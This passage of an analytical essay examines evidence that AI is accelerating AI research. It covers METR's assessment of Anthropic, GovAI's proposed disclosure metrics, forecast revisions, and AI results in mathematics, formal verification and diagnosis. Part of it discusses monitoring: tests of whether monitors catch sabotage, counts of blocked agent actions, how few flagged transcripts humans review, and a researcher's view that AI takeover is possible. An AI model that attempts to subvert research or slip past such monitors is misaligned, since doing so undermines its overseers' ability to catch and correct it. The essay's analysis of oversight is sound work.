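But the two quantities measure different things, because some requests at a company are unclear or impossible, unlike METR's tasks. Suppose that 15% of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier METR example, this alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent couldn't reach 80% success at any task length.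 Naam replies in an addendum to this objection, and to the objections that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

The human times differ too, because METR times newcomers. If newcomers take three times as long as a company's own researchers, a task that METR times at six hours would take OpenAI's researchers two. OpenAI's human times are also estimates, which could be too high or too low.

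Comparing the horizons at 50% success is fairer, because impossible requests matter less at that level. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. METR's figure of 40 hours is nearly 20 times as long. If 15% of requests were impossible, that would account for only about a 1.5-fold difference. Naam's main point therefore holds, even if the 33-fold figure exaggerates the gap.

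Naam also claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. This would matter more for identifying the stage of transformation, because a constant gap affects the level of progress but not the rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster progress. With the same slope of 0.6, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's pace.

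Both findings could be true if agents got better at long tasks while short ones kept failing for other reasons, such as unclear requests. Which finding matters more depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. If researchers can quickly see whether an agent has succeeded, a 50% success rate may be enough to speed them up, but even 80% may be too low if checking takes as long as doing the work.

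### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed their fourteen metrics because benchmarks don't show how much research AI actually does or whether people can still oversee it. The table groups the metrics by what they would show and compares them with what companies publish.

| What it would show | Metric | Company figures by late 2026 |
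|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Scores on AI research tasks | Several companies publish them |
| | AI compared with people, and with people using AI | A few comparisons by Anthropic, without mixed teams |
| How much research AI does | Staff surveys | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No regular figures |
| | How researchers spend their time | OpenAI |
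| | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | No regular figures; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| | How a company divides its compute | Anthropic for one week in July; OpenAI in part |
| | Compute as a share of research spending | OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs |
| | What AI may do without approval | No regular figures |
| Whether progress is faster | Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Mainly outside estimates |
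| Whether people can oversee the work | Tests of whether monitors catch sabotage | OpenAI describes tests but gives no regular detection rate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Several companies publish them |
| | Defects found in AI's work | One retrospective analysis by Anthropic |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Some incidents, and Anthropic's counts of blocked actions |

The last two rows show that even published figures can be incomplete. Anthropic found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how often AI's work contains defects or how long people take to find them.

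Its monitoring figures are more detailed. In August, a system that checks agents' actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. Not every blocked action is an attempt at sabotage, and monitors can miss a successful one, so these numbers don't measure how often agents attempt subversion.

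Several of the other metrics are ambiguous unless companies publish them together. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but a company might hire more at first because AI makes each researcher more valuable. Compute could take up more of the budget because AI is replacing labour or because training runs are getting bigger. Evidence for the second stage would be stronger if researchers spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it, agents inside the company used a growing share of its compute, and the compute needed for a given capability fell faster than before.

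The missing figures on decisions and permissions would be especially useful for recognising the third stage. AI could do 95% of research while progress still depended on people choosing what to study. By Amdahl's law, research could then go at most 20 times faster. If AI did 99%, the limit would rise to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

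These are also among the figures companies have most reason to keep private, because they reveal strategy and possible security weaknesses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Standard definitions would make the totals more useful, and outside checks would make it harder for a company to understate its automation to avoid regulation.

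Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and argues that OpenAI has set a better standard.

Even if companies disclosed more, they could still decide how to interpret the numbers. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold at fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year, and OpenAI's safety framework sets one based on how much AI helps its researchers. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither of the two companies it discusses has proposed values of its published metrics that would trigger limits.

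## An attempt to detect acceleration while it was happening

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, a doubling in the pace of progress is a warning sign, so someone has to be able to detect it. In November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt yet to do this for one company while the change was still under way. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on a small number of models.

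### How long a trend break takes to show

The following example uses invented numbers. An index of AI capability has risen by 10 points a year for a long time, and then the true rate rises to 19. A company releases a new model about every ten weeks (0.2 years). Scores scatter around the trend by about 2 points, because the tests are noisy and some models are better or worse than expected for their release date.

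An analyst can estimate the new rate by fitting a straight line to the models released since the change. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

*standard error = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)*

where *s* is the scatter, *t* is each model's release date and *t̄* is the average date. Four releases come at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 years. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 0.2, so the standard error is 2/√0.2, or about 4.5 points a year. With six releases over a full year, the sum is 0.7 and the standard error falls to about 2.4.

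Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. The table shows how often they would see a difference that large, assuming they know the old slope and the scatter exactly.

| Releases on the new trend | Time from first to last | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 7.1 | 25% |
| 4 | 7 months | 4.5 | 52% |
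| 5 | 10 months | 3.2 | 81% |
| 6 | 12 months | 2.4 | 96% |

After seven months, the analyst has about an even chance of noticing that progress has nearly doubled. Detecting it reliably takes most of a year, and by then the company has made as much progress as it would have in almost two years at the old pace. If the rate had risen only to 13, the analyst would need ten or eleven releases, or about two years, to have a good chance of detecting the change. A tripling would show up after about five months.

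Extra models improve the slope estimate less than extra time does. If the company released a model every five weeks instead of every ten, there would be seven in the first seven months, but the standard error would only fall from 4.5 to 3.8. The estimate's precision depends mostly on how much time separates the first and last models.

Real cases are harder than this one because the old slope is itself an estimate and the analyst doesn't know when the change happened. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes random patterns look like breaks. This is one reason to be wary of false alarms, which Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. An outsider also gets the data late if the company uses its models for months before releasing them.

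### The Mythos Preview jump

One unusually good model can look like a trend break. Suppose the rate in the invented example stays at 10 but the fourth model scores 8 points above the line. Later models may then return to the line or stay 8 points above it.

| What really happens | Fitted slope after four releases | Fitted slope after six |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises to 19 | 19 | 19 |
| One model scores 8 points too high and the next two return to the old line | 22 | 11 |
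| The fourth and all later models score 8 points higher, but the rate stays at 10 | 22 | 20 |

After four releases, the three cases look much the same. After two more, the one-off can be told apart from the others. After a year, a permanent step still looks like a doubled rate, even though the rate never changed. The analyst can allow for a step when fitting the line, but then the slope after the step depends on only three models.

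Claude Mythos Preview created this problem in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, estimated that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two. It also estimated that the 80% time horizon, a measure of task length, had been doubling every three to four months, and that the doubling time would have to fall to one or two months if an acceleration of that size lasted. In November, METR still put the doubling time for the 50% horizon at 3.6 months. That is some evidence against the most dramatic reading of the jump, though METR's figure probably averages over a longer period.

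Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In a passage quoted in the same essay, the company said it had interviewed the people involved, who had made their advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public. The essay suggests another possible cause. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models, so Anthropic may have used more training compute than its usual trend would predict. If so, later models could fall back towards the old pace.

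Opus 4.7, the next release, scored far below Mythos Preview and fell roughly on the earlier trend line. Because Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller tier, its score couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models had stopped improving quickly. Anyone tracking only the latest release could still have concluded that the acceleration was over.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example of another way a curve can bend. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This could happen without either of the two main companies speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. The trend in a capability record can bend for a similar reason when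 the record passes from one company to another.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Following one company from the inside avoids some of these problems. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

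METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR still received more information than it had expected, including the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, which extended its data closer to the present.

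Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The recent unreleased internal models made that hard to maintain, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. But these models may not all be independent evidence. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a reanalysis of METR's chart, that two of them share dates with public models and are probably other versions of the same pretrained model.

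METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the company's redactions.

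### What the slope shows

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
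| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. Most of the METR team thought the pace had probably doubled.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects how precisely the tests measure each model, but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include. The interval also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects the distances between the strongest models and therefore the slope. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was almost no acceleration.

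The old pace is uncertain too. In dprkay's reading, the new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an old one of about 15. METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year, for example, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.9.

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison. The first would weaken METR's conclusion, while the second would leave it largely intact.

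dprkay fitted new lines to the chart to find out how much of the acceleration was a one-time jump, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models and allowing a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the slope before it. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently.

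These fits use few models and no confidential data, but they directly address the possibility of a permanent step. They suggest that the step accounts for part of the measured acceleration and that the pace also rose. dprkay notes, however, that the apparent pattern may be noise, and that index scores may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to new models.

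All these figures concern what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. METR does not know how far the faster progress carries over to messier work, including the research decisions that would matter most to a feedback loop.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An acceleration alone doesn't put a company in the second stage, because people could have caused it. METR confidently ruled out one alternative, faster growth in training compute. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. By October 2026, however, it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

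That 80% is a judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a leading factor. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

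Cotra compared her own calculation with the staff's estimate that AI made them about 12 times as fast. That estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR considered it very loose evidence. The polls also measured how much faster people felt they did their own work, but someone who runs ten quick experiments may still find nothing that improves a model.

Outsiders can't check the stronger evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose where it relied on redacted evidence, so readers can at least tell how much they have to take on trust. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it might not have settled the question.

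Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of METR's assessment. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he confirmed that AI was speeding up the company but said the exact amount was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

METR's findings match the second stage of transformation and rule out the third for now. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have little basis for judging this last finding because Anthropic redacted most of the detail behind it.

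*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's November report should make people doubt METR's conclusion. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should be speeding up similarly, because its models are almost as good. Since July, OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

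This is a reasonable objection, but a flat count of experiments has more than one explanation. If compute limits how many experiments a company can run, better tools could help it choose better experiments without running more of them. The growth models also predict a flat count if compute is becoming a bottleneck, and Anthropic could hit the same limit later. The comparison would be more useful if both companies published how quickly they are reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

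### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

In the version of Anthropic's scaling policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two parts, which Cotra summarises:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating research, and not of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

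Anthropic's public risk report that August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. The private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Calling that "less than 2" is correct, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more. No existing measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the interval around METR's slope estimate is more than one point wide. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

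In its separate review of the risk report, METR accepted that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have reached its early warning threshold. In spring, METR (2026) had said that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and had recommended more leading indicators. By August Anthropic had such an indicator, and the two now disagreed about how to describe what it showed.

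Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on the policy and METR's public findings. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her reading is natural if the threshold applies to the whole acceleration, because the pace of progress has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason. If Anthropic counted only the part that AI caused, the speedup would still be somewhat below 2. The result also depends on the baseline. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier one, and METR is unsure whether its comparison period was unusually slow. The evidence supports "at or near the threshold" much better than a confident yes or no, so a company that waits for certainty will probably act late.

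METR dated the change of pace to October 2025, began investigating ten months later and published its finding in November 2026. The thirteen-month delay was about as long as the invented example would suggest, even though METR had access to internal models.

### Reasoning training as a rival explanation

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, around the arrival of reasoning models, came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster then, but their rate of increase doubled in late 2025. That change is visible even in the public index, which includes no internal models.

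So each company's pace has doubled once, at different times, and the frontier has not advanced four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first doubling, because they weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause. Perhaps Anthropic got the gain from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This explanation would account for METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when all developers' models are included, since the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. OpenAI's example shows that a new training method can keep progress at a higher rate for a long time, so Anthropic's continued fast progress a year later doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

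The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, though not a decisive one. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the slope changed. The explanation therefore works only if the gain came from greatly scaling up reasoning training, not from introducing it. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic scaled it up.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's recent progress includes better pretraining. Kaplan reported a much lower loss for the company's November model than for earlier ones, and reasoning training can't directly improve that number because it comes after pretraining. But this model appeared after METR had finished its work, and human researchers could have improved pretraining too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains OpenAI's fall in loss similarly, arguing that the company fixed long-standing problems with its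 pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

METR attributed the current pace mostly to AI even after seeing data on training compute in each domain, which nostalgebraist had not seen, so its judgment deserves some weight. But on the public evidence alone, reasoning training could explain much of the original change in slope, and the case that AI now sustains the faster pace depends heavily on what Anthropic redacted.

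The next year should help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic had a one-time gain from a new method, its progress on the index should continue in a straight line and eventually slow down. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If AI is the main cause and the feedback loop is strong enough, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve. Another year of straight-line progress would make an imminent explosion less likely, but it would not rule out AI's help, because that help could be growing just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

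### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. The forecasting group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI self-improvement. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which corresponds to the third stage. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

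Before the update, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably come in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

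Lifland and colleagues first convert METR's findings into an acceleration of 1.7 times from AI alone. Taking 80% of one doubling gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). An acceleration of 1.7 times is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

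They then estimate the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
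| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Three rely on METR's estimate or on progress at the same pace, and two more use reports from staff or Anthropic's own models about AI's contribution. The method that gives the earliest date also has the most questionable step. Lifland and colleagues ran their old model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, even though those runs were very unlikely under the model. The model may therefore be wrong in ways that also affect the later parts of those runs. When they also required the runs to match an AI-caused acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked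 for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Suppose, in another invented example, that someone gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress this much. An investigation would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it weren't. After a positive report, the chance should rise from 4% to 18%. For it to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 3%. METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a rate that low is hard to defend from the AECI alone. The redacted evidence might justify a 50% forecast, and so might distrust of the model that produced the 4%.

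The estimate of AI's contribution also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the overall acceleration is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's share is only about 1.2. That is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If the overall acceleration is 3 times, the high end, AI's share is about 2.4, which would make even the group's new forecasts look low.

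Others revised their views in the same direction, by different amounts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he had already believed the companies when they said that AI was speeding up their research.

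## Scientific results as an indicator

Most of these forecasts concern AI research. The fourth stage of transformation begins when fields far from AI also speed up. Evidence for that has to come from scientific discoveries arriving sooner than they would have without AI, in many fields at once. One spectacular result isn't enough, because science has always had those. No indicator measures this speedup directly, but solved problems, effort saved, contests against experts and the output of whole fields each measure part of it.

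### Open problems in mathematics

AI helped settle several of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the best arrangement then known, a rescaled square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

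In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The conjecture, which Terence Tao explains in the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's counterexample is a three-dimensional map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

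On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

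People did different amounts of the work each time:

| Result | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Found the disproof alone | Chose the problems, ran the model, checked and explained the proof, improved the bound |
| Jacobian conjecture | Did work that led to the counterexample | Akhil Mathew prompted the question; Alpöge worked with the model |
| Riemann hypothesis | Supplied much of the technical argument | Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude throughout |

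The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the unit distance paper has no human co-authors. Alpöge, who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, had been preparing for it since he was a student, and he set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Nobody can separate his contribution from Claude's, so we can't tell from the proof how soon AI would have found it with a less expert partner.

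Computers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis quickly. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct and proved the right statement.

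Understanding the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis takes longer than checking it by computer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide for human readers. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A list of solved problems can include the result as soon as a computer accepts the proof, but other mathematicians can build on its ideas only once somebody understands them.

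### A list without a denominator

A list of solved problems can't saturate, because mathematicians have an endless supply of open ones. But it omits failed attempts. Suppose a model can solve 1% of the problems people give it. It would solve about one problem out of 100 and about 40 out of 4,000, so the list could become 40 times longer without the model improving. OpenAI found the unit distance proof by running its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and did not say how many problems the collection contained.

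OpenAI was more open about its next large release. In October it published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model, a success rate of 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. A company can raise or lower its success rate by choosing easier or harder problems, so the fall doesn't mean that the model got worse.

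Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost per result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per solved problem would be about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. That would still be cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

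A fixed test avoids the problem of unreported failures. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours each to solve the same ten problems without human help. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. With only ten problems, though, a system that could solve half of all such problems would get seven or more right 17% of the time. The test also has little room left to measure further progress, because the best system already solves nine of the ten problems.

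People could choose a long list of open problems in advance and track the share solved each year. This would measure the pace of mathematics better than a series of announcements does, and a long list would leave plenty of room for progress. One such list already exists, though AI systems ranked the problems. It contains the 500 open problems they consider most important in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues count 90 of these that OpenAI's October release addressed.

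The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to a target that people chose beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who grants that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but points out that people had named this one in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Few expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The proof is strong evidence that AI's mathematical ability had exceeded expectations, though a single result can't show how fast it is improving.

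All these results also come from mathematics, where computers or experts can check an answer without running an experiment. This makes the field well suited to reinforcement learning and its successes easy to recognise. Williams suggests that models' ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and their weakness on tasks that call for judgement supports this.

Even within mathematics, some results add much more to our understanding than others, but a list counts them equally. Several experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that such proofs usually require new insights that also help with other problems. The model instead found a counterexample by using known tools in a new place. Still, Daniel Litt of the University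 of Toronto called the result the first from autonomous AI he found exciting in itself and not just as a leading indicator, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

### Comparing AI with an earlier human effort

Cost and time are easier to compare across fields than the importance of discoveries. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such proofs have historically taken years of expert effort. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. At 20 person-years per library, Claude's work would amount to about 2,500 person-years.

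That figure would be badly wrong, mainly because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 team proved that its code does exactly what a detailed specification requires. Claude proved that certain programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A sorting program that returned every list unsorted could meet Claude's standard, but it could not be proved to match a specification that requires sorted output.

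Claude's proofs also don't cover whole libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 entry points, about two per library, where test programs feed in data. The guarantees hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of the computer.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that about nine of the human team's 20 person-years went into methods and tools, and estimates that verifying another kernel in the same way would take six. Comparing Claude with the full 20 therefore counts time the team spent inventing techniques that later projects could reuse.

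Some differences favour Claude. It worked on ordinary libraries, whereas the seL4 team wrote its kernel with verification in mind. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, but length doesn't show how much effort was saved, because AI often writes far more than a task needs. The Riemann proof, for example, shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days.

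For a better comparison, experts could prove the same properties for a random sample of the 239 entry points and record their hours. Those hours would still overstate the labour Claude replaced, because few people would have paid experts to write these proofs, just as nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on Claude's 800 fixes.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to formalise the theorem's proof, which means turning it into steps a computer can check. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same task in the same programming language since 2024. Claude wrote 13 million lines, or about 14 a second, so it probably ran as many copies in parallel, and 11 days greatly understates the total work. The mathematicians also wanted to produce well-organised code that other projects could use. Even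 so, this is good evidence that AI can now shorten some mathematical work from years to days.

### Diagnosis against physicians

Comparing AI with experts on the same cases avoids the need to find a matching historical project. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes such a study, which Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

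| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The design is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because each participant has to decide what to find out next. The smaller gap on typical cases, 33 percentage points instead of 47, is probably a better guide to everyday medicine. The very hard cases also put generalists at a disadvantage, since in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist.

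A simulation answers every question clearly, but real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or leave them out from embarrassment. A physician may also notice something that no one thought to write down. A patient's condition can change while tests are being done. Journals also choose instructive cases with a known answer, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing serious.

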